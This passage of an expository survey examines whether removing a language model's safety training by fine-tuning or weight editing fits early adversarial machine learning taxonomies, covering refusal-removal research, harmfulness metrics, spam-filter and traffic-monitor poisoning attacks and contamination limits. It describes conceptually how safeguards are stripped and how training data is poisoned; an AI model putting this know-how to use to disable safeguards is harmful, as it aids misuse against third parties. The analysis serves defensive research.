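# Fine-tuning access and possession of weights as attacker capabilities outside the early taxonomies of machine learning attacks

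## Language models, safety training and two kinds of access to training

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defenses against those attacks. Researchers developed the field's early classifications of attacks between 2006 and 2011, when they mostly studied spam filters and intrusion detectors. In these classifications, the defender runs the training, and the attacker either adds malicious examples to the training data (a causative attack) or sends crafted inputs to the trained system without influencing training (an exploratory attack).

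Outsiders can now train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some companies accept a file of examples from a customer and train a model on it. Others publish the model for anyone to download and alter. People with either kind of access can remove the training that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests, often with very little data. Researchers disagree about whether the early classifications of machine learning attacks cover this. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how developers make a language model and which parts of the process outsiders can access.

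### From raw text to a model that refuses

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. In each computation, the model converts the text into lists of numbers, and a series of layers multiplies those lists by large tables of other numbers. The numbers in the tables are the weights, which are set by training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The lists passing through the layers are the activations, which exist only while the model processes a particular text. Somebody who has the weights can run the model, observe its activations, and change the weights or the activations.

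Developers set a language model's weights in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of internet text of mixed quality. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is not yet an assistant, and may well continue a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of well-written answers. Next, people compare answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. Safety training is the part of these later stages that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It uses the same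 training methods as the rest, with different examples.

How much can such a short finish change? According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training merely brings it to the surface. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this loose idea into a quantity. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it may use the model's weights:

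$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the score to reach, $\theta$ the weights and $P_\theta$ a program with access to them. If the model already contains most of what the task needs, the program can be short. Nobody can compute the minimum length exactly, so the researchers built programs from compressed training examples, small weight changes or prompts, and used each program's length as an upper bound. They tested three open models on mathematics, translation and following instructions. On some of the tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results. Models that had only been pretrained could also reach strong scores, but reaching their best scores typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training reduced that length by several orders of magnitude.

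Critics of the hypothesis had pointed out that on many tasks a model keeps improving with much further training, which would be odd if it already had the ability. The measurements are consistent with both views, since the ability is present after pretraining but hard to reach until later training makes it easy.

None of the three tasks was refusal, so this evidence applies to safety training only by analogy. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises more direct evidence from Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's capabilities and that removing the wrapper restores the earlier behaviour. The same survey describes research suggesting that safety training mainly constrains the first few tokens of a reply. A model that has learned to open with an apology can therefore still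 produce what it would have written after a different opening. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats this kind of safety training as fragile, and describes the alternative of filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model has less to recover. For models trained in the usual way, then, safety training mostly changes whether the model answers and leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place.

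### Fine-tuning as arithmetic

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small dataset. Each example pairs a request with the answer the trainer would like to see. A formula called the loss measures how far the model is from giving those answers, and training looks for a change to the weights that makes the loss small. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses the standard loss, which in compact notation is:

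$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl(-\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\bigr)$$

There are $m$ examples. In each, $x_i$ is the model's input (the system prompt, then the user's request) and $y_i$ is the target answer. $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model computes with weights $\theta$. The term $-\log p$ is zero when the model assigns the target answer a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Since the model produces text one token at a time, the loss for an answer is a sum over its tokens and does not include the tokens of the request.

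To lower the loss, the trainer computes its gradient, which records for every weight how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Then every weight moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning repeats this over the dataset. Nothing in either formula depends on what the answers contain. If the target answers are refusals, this is safety training. If they comply with the same requests, the identical procedure pushes the other way.

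Moving every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and in practice many people use a cheaper form, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to some of the tables. If $W$ is one of the model's tables, the fine-tuned model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. Take a table of 1,000 by 1,000, which holds a million weights. A $B$ of 1,000 by 4 and an $A$ of 4 by 1,000 hold 8,000 numbers between them, yet their product is a full-sized correction. The price is that only corrections of a restricted kind can have this shape. The restriction seems to cost little. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, note that training less than 1% of a model's weights typically brings large gains on the task in hand. They ran all their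 own experiments, on models of up to 8 billion weights, on a single graphics processor. The pair $B$ and $A$, called an adapter, also makes a small file that people can pass around separately from the model.

### Who holds what

An outsider's powers depend on which parts of this process are in the outsider's hands. Four levels of access cover most cases.

| Access | Training data | Training algorithm | Weights | Logs |
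|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, including the user's requests |
| Fine-tuning service | Customer supplies the new examples; provider receives a copy | Provider runs it; customer picks among the options on offer | Provider | Provider, including the uploaded examples and later use |
| Downloaded weights | User | User | User, along with the developer and everyone else who downloaded them | User, if anyone |
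| Stolen weights | Thief | Thief | Thief and developer | Thief, if anyone; the developer has at most traces of the break-in |

The two middle rows are the two kinds of access to training that the old classifications do not cover. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes a service in which the customer uploads a file of prompts and desired outputs, OpenAI updates the model's weights, and the customer gets back a name by which to call the new model. The weights never leave the company. OpenAI is closing this service. Since 7 May 2026 it has accepted no fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

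Other arrangements fall between the rows. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* is a service for training open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download). The customer supplies the data, controls the algorithm by writing the loss and the training loop, and can take the trained weights away at the end. But the training runs on the company's machines, so the company could watch it.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe in *TamperBench*, a benchmark for how well open-weight models resist modification, that people who download such models can redistribute and adapt them without oversight, so the developer cannot enforce a safeguard during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. Any protection must therefore be in the weights at release.

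Someone who steals a model's weights has the same technical powers as someone who downloads openly released ones, and differs only in lacking permission and in how they got the weights. A thief might try to reconstruct a model by sending it queries, but Vassilev and colleagues report only partial success against commercial language models. Researchers recovered the length of the internal vectors and one of the weight matrices, up to certain symmetries. A complete copy more plausibly comes from breaking into the computers that store the model. NIST's taxonomy leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity, which is one reason the literature on machine learning attacks contains little about weight theft itself.

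### Measuring what a change did

The simplest way to test whether fine-tuning has removed a model's safeguards is to send it a list of harmful requests and measure the share that it answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues assembled 1,840 such requests from four existing collections and used two automated judges to assess the replies. One judged whether the model had complied, and the other judged whether the reply was harmful. These can differ because a model may respond to a dangerous request with a warning and some general information, which is neither a refusal nor much use to a wrongdoer. The judges sometimes disagreed, so a study's conclusion about how fine-tuning affects safety can depend on which judge it used.

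A count of answers also treats a vague reply and a detailed one alike. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a graded score, now in wide use. A judge, itself a language model, decides whether the reply was a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it was. The judge has instructions to lean towards the higher rating when unsure how convincing or specific a reply is. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula, which applies once both ratings have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

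$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

The refusal value is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not, and a reply that refuses always scores 0. If a reply is not a refusal and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, those ratings are converted to 0.75 and 0.5, and the reply scores their average, 0.625. The model's harmfulness score is the average score over many requests.

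Even this can mislead, since training can ruin a model's ability to answer questions as well as weaken its safeguards. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice science questions, after which it answered safety questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard, the Meta classifier they used to judge harmfulness, labelled many of these meaningless letters unsafe, so the model appeared more dangerous when it had actually become useless.

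Hossain and colleagues therefore check that general ability survived, counting an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, drops by no more than 10% of its earlier value. Without that condition, some of their altered models looked very harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous. The exact limit matters, because harmfulness scores were higher when they allowed a 20% drop. When MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, their tests of coding, mathematics, conversation and following instructions also fell by at least 10% between 79% and 89% of the time. A drop in MMLU-Pro is therefore a reasonable warning of wider losses, but a steady score does not establish that a model has kept its other abilities, including any specialised skill a given misuse would need.

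### Threat models, taxonomies and three answers

Each of these measurements depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and of what the defender can do in return. Without one, the claim that a defence works has no definite meaning, because a safeguard that holds against somebody typing into a chat window may fail immediately against somebody with the weights. Hossain and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and change all weights and activations, and report the worst damage they could find across many attempts. Li and colleagues distinguish attackers by their point of entry, such as the training data, the weights, or a service that accepts uploads and returns only outputs.

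An attack taxonomy sorts threat models into classes. Vassilev and colleagues want theirs to give different professions a common language and to inform later standards and practice guides. Grouping attacks also helps researchers, because a defence against one attack is worth trying against others in its class. The grouping depends on what the taxonomy sorts by. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts by the direction of influence between data and models, which puts harmful fine-tuning in the same class as training-data poisoning and prompts that trick a finished model into answering. Sorting by who runs the training would separate the fine-tuning of downloaded weights from the other two, because the person fine-tuning the weights runs the training alone, whereas the defender runs it in the other two cases.

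The literature contains three possible ways to classify fine-tuning away a model's refusals or editing its weights directly. The first is to call it a causative attack, because the attacker changes what the model learns by choosing its training data, though the attacker controls a far larger share of that data than earlier writers had in mind. The second is to put it in a new category, because the attacker has powers over the algorithm and the weights that only the defender had in the old taxonomy. The third is to treat it as outside adversarial machine learning altogether, because whoever releases a model gives others an ability, and changing the model afterwards is a way of using that ability.

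## The attack taxonomy of 2006 to 2011 and its trusted learner

The early taxonomy came from a group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, and grew over several papers. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed the first version, using a network intrusion detector as its running example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) described each attack as a game between an attacker and a defender, and applied the taxonomy to a spam filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), whose title NIST's taxonomy later reused, added attacks on privacy and described the game most compactly.

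The systems in these papers are mostly classifiers, programs that sort inputs into harmful and benign. A false negative is a harmful input that the classifier lets through, and a false positive is a benign input that it blocks. The 2006 paper already distinguishes an attack, which targets the learner guarding a computer system, from an intrusion, which targets the system itself.

### Three axes

The first axis, influence, describes what the attacker can do and separates causative attacks from exploratory ones. An exploratory attacker can often watch how the trained classifier handles each input and adjust the next input in response.

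The second axis is the type of security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs through as false negatives. An availability attack causes so many errors, usually false positives, that the system becomes useless or legitimate users lose service. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner.

The third axis, specificity, runs from targeted attacks, which focus on one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, which aim for any of a broad class of errors. A spammer with one advertisement to deliver is at the targeted end, while a spammer who needs only one of many variants to get through is at the indiscriminate end.

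Influence and security violation together give four main classes. Barreno and colleagues illustrated each in 2010 with an attack on a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | The spammer rearranges the words of a planned advertisement into harmless messages. The filter trains on them as legitimate mail and later lets the advertisement through. | The attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words. The filter trains on it and starts to block ordinary mail. |
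| **Exploratory** | The spammer misspells or replaces suspicious words until the finished filter accepts the message. | The attacker sends out spam with the victim's address as the sender. Bounced messages and angry replies then bury the victim's real mail. |

The example in the last cell fits least well, since the flood of replies would annoy even someone with no spam filter. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this kind on the learning part of a system, and suspected that an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to deny service.

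In the doctoral dissertation *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) calls causative attacks the more fundamental attacks on learning. Many kinds of software mishandle a cleverly altered input, but only software that learns from data can learn a false model from an attacker. The causative class is therefore the obvious place to look for fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals.

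### The game, move by move

The influence axis determines which moves each player has. The other two axes determine which errors the attacker wants. In the version by Huang and colleagues, the game runs as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm $H$.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures for corrupting data, $A^{(\text{train})}$ and $A^{(\text{eval})}$, possibly knowing $H$.
3. The defender's system obtains a training set $D^{(\text{train})}$, contaminated by $A^{(\text{train})}$, and learns a classifier from it: $f \leftarrow H(D^{(\text{train})})$.
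4. The classifier meets new data $D^{(\text{eval})}$, contaminated by $A^{(\text{eval})}$. For each input $x$ with true label $y$, the evaluation compares the prediction $f(x)$ with $y$.

An exploratory attack does not use $A^{(\text{train})}$, whereas in a causative attack the attacker has both procedures and so has some indirect influence on $f$.

The letter $H$ covers a good deal. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues gave the form that many learning algorithms take:

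$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \Omega} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda \rho(f)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of classifiers under consideration, $\ell$ is the loss for a wrong prediction, $\rho$ is a penalty on complicated classifiers and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Choosing $H$ means choosing all of these and the method for finding the minimum. The loss used in fine-tuning a language model is also a sum of this type, over tokens instead of spam labels. Anyone who writes that loss and runs the training is therefore choosing $H$, which is the defender's first move in the game.

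The 2010 version also defines a cost function $C(x, f(x), y)$ for each prediction, and the total over the evaluation data determines the result for both players. Barreno's dissertation generally treats the game as zero-sum, so the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The players can also repeat the game, which is closer to practice because a spam filter that never retrained would soon be out of date.

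### Poisoning a spam filter

The best-known example is an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) considers an organisation that retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker can write the body of an email but not arbitrary headers, and the filter always trains on the attacker's messages as spam. That label is correct, so the attack does not require anyone to mislabel the messages.

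SpamBayes gives every word (strictly, every token) a score for how strongly it indicates spam. The raw score of a word $w$ is

$$\frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

where $s_w$ is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain $w$, and $h_w$ is the same share for the legitimate messages. The filter adjusts the score towards a preset value when it has seen the word only a few times. It then combines the most telling words of a new message into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

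In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that each contain a huge list of words. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and some fairly rare word appears in ten of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its raw score is 0. Now add 101 attack messages that contain it. The word is then in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or 1.98%, and still in 0.2% of the legitimate ones. The score becomes

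$$\frac{0.0198}{0.0198 + 0.002} \approx 0.91$$

The spam score of a common word that appears in 2,500 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages barely changes, from 0.29 to 0.30, so the attack mostly affects rare words. Any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate email, but Huang and colleagues explain that several rare words probably will, and the attack has raised all their scores.

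Nelson and colleagues started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages until these made up between 0.1% and 10% of the set. At 1%, or 101 messages, attack messages containing the 90,000 most common words from the Usenet discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings common in email. As the attacker's share rose, a simulated ideal attack containing every possible word quickly made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) repeated the test with 2,000 messages, three quarters of them spam, and the filter again became unusable at 1%.

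The 2010 paper breaks the losses down for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, where a 1% share is only about ten emails. The rows show how the filter labelled legitimate mail:

| Attack messages in the training set | Legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| 1%, English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| 1%, Usenet word list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| 1%, every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

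The 1% figure counts messages, and the attack messages are very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 of them, 2% of the messages, contain about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original training set, which means the attacker has supplied about 86% of the tokens. The contamination fraction, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured in messages or tokens.

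It is unclear how often spammers did this. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, pointed to a similar attack described in 2004 and reported no sign of spammers using it in the four years since. Nelson's dissertation reproduces some real emails that look suspiciously like dictionary or targeted poisoning. They are full of rare words, and at least one contains no advertisement, but their text alone cannot establish why somebody sent them.

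Barreno and colleagues tested a defence that trains small filters with and without each new message and discards the message if it sharply lowers accuracy. This caught every dictionary attack message in their tests. The filter then recognised 95% of legitimate mail, slightly below the 97% it recognised without an attack, and training took about a hundred times as long. The defence did much worse against messages designed to block a particular future email, because the test mail seldom resembled the target. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, the defence removed only a quarter of the attack messages.

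### Poisoning a traffic monitor

The other case study is an integrity attack on a detector for a backbone network, which carries internet traffic between cities. The detector records the volume of traffic on each link. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find a small number of patterns that account for most of the normal variation, and it raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from them.

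The attacker wants the detector to miss a planned denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic along one route. During the training week, the attacker sends varying amounts of junk traffic, called chaff, along that route. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most, so these swings shift the learned patterns towards the target route and make a large surge there look more normal. Huang and colleagues report that an attacker who could see only the traffic on the local link raised the share of missed floods from 3.67% to 28% with chaff that increased average link traffic by 10%.

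An attacker can spread this over many weeks, starting with a little chaff and increasing it by a fixed percentage each week. The researchers called this Boiling Frog poisoning. In their tests, the defender removed every anomaly the detector had found before retraining it, but much of the chaff survived because it increased gradually. Weekly growth of 5% or 15% substantially increased the number of missed floods within a few weeks. Slower growth took longer to have an effect but was harder to notice.

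In what Huang and colleagues call an insertion model, a spammer can write anything in a few messages but cannot change the rest. In their alteration model, a network attacker can affect every measurement, but only by adding to traffic that other people also generate. In both cases, part of the training data comes from other sources, which limits what the attacker can achieve.

### What the attacker cannot do

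In both case studies, the defender chooses and runs $H$, the attacker contributes only part of the data, and the defender uses the resulting $f$. The attack harms the owner of $f$, who loses email or fails to notice a flood. Nelson and colleagues use "user" and "victim" interchangeably.

The trusted-learner assumption, that the defender chooses the learning algorithm, runs it and deploys the result, is built into the mathematics. In the 2010 notation, $H$ takes a dataset and returns a classifier in $\Omega$. The attacker's two procedures return probability distributions over examples, from which the training and evaluation data are drawn. Neither returns a classifier or a learning algorithm, so the attacker can steer the learned classifier $f$ only towards those that $H$ would produce from some dataset within the attacker's reach. For example, if $H$ can produce only spherical decision boundaries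 of a fixed size, poisoned data cannot make it produce a cubic one.

The game therefore has no move for someone who edits a model's weights, because that person writes $f$ directly. Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it supplies training data, as a causative attacker does, but also chooses $H$. A customer of a fine-tuning service is closer to the original attacker, since the provider still runs the training.

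The Berkeley group's defences against causative attacks depend on the same assumption. They change the defender's learning procedure by discarding suspicious messages, replacing PCA with a version less sensitive to outliers, or penalising complicated classifiers. These changes work because the attacker has to go through that procedure, but a person who runs the training can leave them out.

The limit on the attacker's share of the data is less firm. A causative attack requires influence over the training data, but its definition sets no maximum, and Barreno and colleagues briefly consider an attacker who controls all of it. Their experiments use small shares because that is all a spammer can realistically control.

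The game assigns costs only to an attacker and a defender. If somebody removes a language model's refusals and uses the answers to hurt a third person, the game leaves out that person's injury unless the developer counts it as one of its own costs.

### Why nobody needed the missing move

Trusting the learner made sense for spam filters and intrusion detectors. A spammer normally reaches a filter through the mail it receives. Someone who could replace the filter's files would already have broken into the computer and would have little need to poison the training data.

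A private copy of the filter would also have been of little use to a spammer. The source code of SpamBayes was public, so any spammer could have trained a copy to accept spam, but that copy would not have been filtering anyone's inbox. The spammer needed the recipient's own filter to make errors. With a language model, the attacker may want the answer itself, which a copy on the attacker's own computer can produce just as well. This difference, more than any difference in training methods, explains why the taxonomy's omission of attackers who train their own copy did not matter in 2006 but does now.

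The researchers knew that attackers could train models. Both the 2006 and 2011 papers describe John Graham-Cumming's 2004 "Bayes vs. Bayes" attack, in which the attacker trains a second spam filter on feedback from the first and uses it to find words that will get spam through. Huang and colleagues discuss it under exploratory attacks, which fits their definitions because the attack doesn't change the victim's filter.

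The early taxonomies generally assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. This followed Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography that security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Huang and colleagues note that an attacker who also knew the features and all the data could reconstruct the classifier exactly. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a later paper in the same tradition, likewise gives the attacker the algorithm and the training data to study the worst case. The taxonomies therefore already covered an attacker with an exact copy of $f$, and they treated that copy as knowledge useful for designing inputs or poison for the defender's system.

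Huang and colleagues come close to addressing whether they deliberately excluded an attacker who does the training in three places. They observe that malicious users of a web-based mail service may deliberately mislabel messages, and leave this "insider threat" to future work. They describe research on training with untrusted third parties, including on cloud computers, as a separate line of work concerned with sharing individual data points safely. They also discuss publishing a learned classifier's weights, but as a privacy question about how much noise the publisher must add so that nobody can infer the training examples. They do not consider what else a recipient might do with the weights.

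This evidence suggests that the early researchers mostly had no reason to consider an attacker who chooses $H$. None of the three papers argues that such an attacker falls outside adversarial machine learning. Still, Huang and colleagues define the attacker as someone who manipulates data to mis-train or evade an algorithm "chosen by the defender". Including people who train the model themselves means changing that premise, a bigger change than adding an example to an existing class.

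### The cost of moving a detector

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues also asked how much work a causative attack requires. They answered this for a very simple detector, but their analysis is an early example of measuring security by how much work an attacker must do, as researchers now do for released weights.

The detector accepts as normal every point within a distance $R$ of the average of its training data. It retrains in rounds, keeping all the points it has accepted so far. To get a point $G$ outside this region accepted, the attacker has to drag the average towards $G$. The best place for each new batch is on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of $G$, since anything further out would be rejected.

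Let $M_i$ be the total number of points the attacker has placed after round $i$. The new batch makes up a share $1 - M_{i-1}/M_i$ of the data and lies a distance $R$ from the old average, so the average moves by that share of $R$. Suppose for now that the attacker supplies all the data. The first round then moves the average by a whole radius, and after $T$ rounds the total movement, measured in radii, is

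$$D = T - \sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}$$

Every point the attacker adds helps once and then becomes dead weight, because it stays in the average and makes the next move harder. With a fixed number of rounds, the best plan is to multiply the total by the same factor each time. Working backwards from that plan gives a lower bound on $M$, the number of points needed to move the average by $D$ radii when $D$ is greater than 1:

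$$M \ge \left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}$$

As the number of rounds grows, the bound falls towards $e^{D-1}$. Moving the detector five radii takes at least 199 points in ten rounds and at least 55 with unlimited rounds. Even with unlimited rounds, the number of points needed grows exponentially with distance.

For short distances this bound is almost empty, since the first point alone moves the average by a radius. Starting the detector with $N$ legitimate points gives a stronger one:

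$$M \ge N\left(e^{D} - 1\right)$$

With 1,000 legitimate points, moving one radius takes at least 1,719 attack points, and moving two takes about 6,400. The drawback, as Huang and colleagues point out, is that a detector that never discards old data also becomes slow to adapt when normal behaviour really changes.

Barreno and colleagues describe the attacker in the first bound as having "complete control". This attacker knows the algorithm and its current state and supplies every data point. They resemble someone fine-tuning a downloaded model, except that the defender still controls the retraining rule, and the exponential effort comes entirely from that rule. An attacker who could write to the detector's memory would set the centre to $G$ directly, with the same effort however far away $G$ was.

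## Limits on contaminated data, and an attacker who supplies all of it

The analysis of the moving detector counts the points an attacker needs to shift a particular learner. Learning theorists had already asked what share of the training data an attacker needs to defeat any learner. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) gives the best-known answer. Barreno's dissertation lists this result under every kind of causative attack, with the caution that not all learning systems fit the framework behind the result.

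### Two worlds with the same data

The framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A true rule, the target, gives every input its correct label. The learner receives random labeled examples and must, with high probability, find a rule that mislabels less than a share $\varepsilon$ of new inputs from the same source. In the malicious version, the attacker gets to replace each example with probability $\beta$, choosing both the new input and its label. In a large sample, the contamination fraction is close to $\beta$.

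Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of an organisation's mail consists of newsletters, and that the spam filter already sorts everything else correctly. In one possible world newsletters are legitimate, and in the other they are spam. For simplicity, treat all newsletters as identical, so that the filter has to label them all the same way. In each world the attacker inserts newsletters with the wrong label:

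| Share of the training data | World 1: newsletters are legitimate | World 2: newsletters are spam |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletters marked legitimate | $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$, honest | $\beta$, from the attacker |
| Newsletters marked spam | $\beta$, from the attacker | $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$, honest |
| Other mail | $(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)$, honest | $(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)$, honest |

The two columns become identical when

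$$\beta = (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9.1%. Suppose 1,000 honest messages include 100 newsletters, and the attacker adds 100 more with the opposite label. The filter's owner has 100 newsletters marked legitimate and 100 marked spam, and cannot tell which hundred is honest. Whichever label the filter gives newsletters, it will misclassify 10% of the honest mail if the other label is correct. An attacker who controls a larger share of the data can produce the same mixture by behaving honestly part of the time.

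More data or computing power would not help the learner, because both worlds would keep producing the same examples. Kearns and Li's own proof uses four inputs and separate supplies of positive and negative examples, but it reaches the same equation. They allow the attacker unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner's internal state, but the attacker in the proof needs very little of this because it only inserts one fixed input into each supply.

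They also show that the limit is roughly right. A learner that picks a rule with close to the fewest possible disagreements with a large enough sample will succeed if $\beta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$, which is 2.5% in the example, although finding such a rule may take impractically long. Learners that see only one class of example tolerate far less contamination. If the target is a list of conditions on $n$ yes-or-no features, a learner that sees only positive examples can tolerate less than $\varepsilon/(n-1)$, or 0.1% for 101 features and the same 10% error. This matters for anomaly detectors, which often learn from normal behaviour alone.

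Random mistakes do much less harm. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that many learners can be adapted to reach arbitrarily high accuracy when labels are flipped at random at any fixed rate below one half. If 20% of all labels are flipped at random, about 80 of the 100 newsletters still have the right label. The attacker needs fewer errors because they can all go in the one place where the two targets differ.

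An attacker who can see the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt needs to corrupt even fewer. If 100 of 1,000 messages are newsletters, changing the labels on 50 of them splits the newsletters evenly between the two labels, with a contamination fraction $\beta$ of only 5%. This agrees with the general limits Blanc and colleagues give for learners that do not randomise their predictions. For these learners, the best achievable error is $2\beta$ against this stronger attacker and $\beta/(1-\beta)$ against Kearns and Li's.

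### One half, and an honest minority

Robust statistics, an older field, asks when bad data can push an estimate as far from the truth as the attacker likes. The answer for a given estimator is its breakdown point. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, give the usual definition for an estimator $T$ and an honest dataset $D$:

$$\beta^*(T, D) = \min_m \left\{ \frac{m}{|D|+m} \;:\; \sup_{|O|=m} \bigl|T(D \cup O) - T(D)\bigr| = \infty \right\}$$

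Here $O$ is a set of $m$ points that the attacker adds. The breakdown point is the smallest contamination fraction at which the attacker can move the estimate arbitrarily far by choosing those points.

If an attacker adds one large enough value to the five measurements 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12, the mean moves as far as the attacker wants. The mean's breakdown point is therefore $1/6$, or $1/(N+1)$ for $N$ honest points. After four such additions the median is still only 12, the middle of the nine values, but it fails at the fifth, when half the data are false. This is why the outlier-resistant version of PCA that Huang and colleagues used in their traffic monitor measures spread with a median instead of the variance used in ordinary PCA.

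One half is the best that any estimator can do if it shifts and stretches along with the data, as a sensible measure of the centre should. Beyond that point, two different true averages can produce the same corrupted dataset, much like the two worlds of the newsletters. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, worked out how things get worse on the way there. Suppose an attacker corrupts $k$ of $N$ points from a bell-shaped distribution with $n$ dimensions and variance $\sigma^2$ in each, so that $\beta = k/N$. Up to a constant factor, the smallest squared error that an estimator can guarantee is

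$$\max\left\{ \frac{\sigma^2 n}{N-2k},\;\; \sigma^2\beta^2\left(1+\log\frac{1}{1-2\beta}\right) \right\}$$

The first term is the error one would expect from $N-2k$ clean points. Roughly, each false point cancels a clean one, so 1,000 points, 450 of them false, count as about 100 clean ones. The second term depends only on the contamination fraction $\beta$, so collecting more data at the same $\beta$ does not reduce it. Both terms grow without limit as $\beta$ approaches one half.

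Honest data can still be useful when they are a minority, if the learner may give more than one answer. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, proved such guarantees for a wide range of problems in which only a share $\alpha$ of the data is honest. If $\alpha$ is 10%, an attacker can build nine false clusters that look just like the real one, so the list needs about ten entries. The attacker can't do much better, because false points that resemble the honest ones have little effect on the answer, and those that differ sharply form clusters that the learner can separate. When the task is to estimate an average, the best entry's error is at most of order $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\sigma$ bounds the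 spread of the honest data.

### A certificate for one prediction

These limits concern a learner's overall accuracy. A certified defence instead guarantees that a particular prediction would have been the same if an attacker had tampered with up to a stated number of training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains such a guarantee for image classifiers by voting. The defender assigns each training image to one of $k$ groups using a fixed calculation, such as the sum of its pixel values, then trains a separate classifier on each group. The prediction is the class with the most votes.

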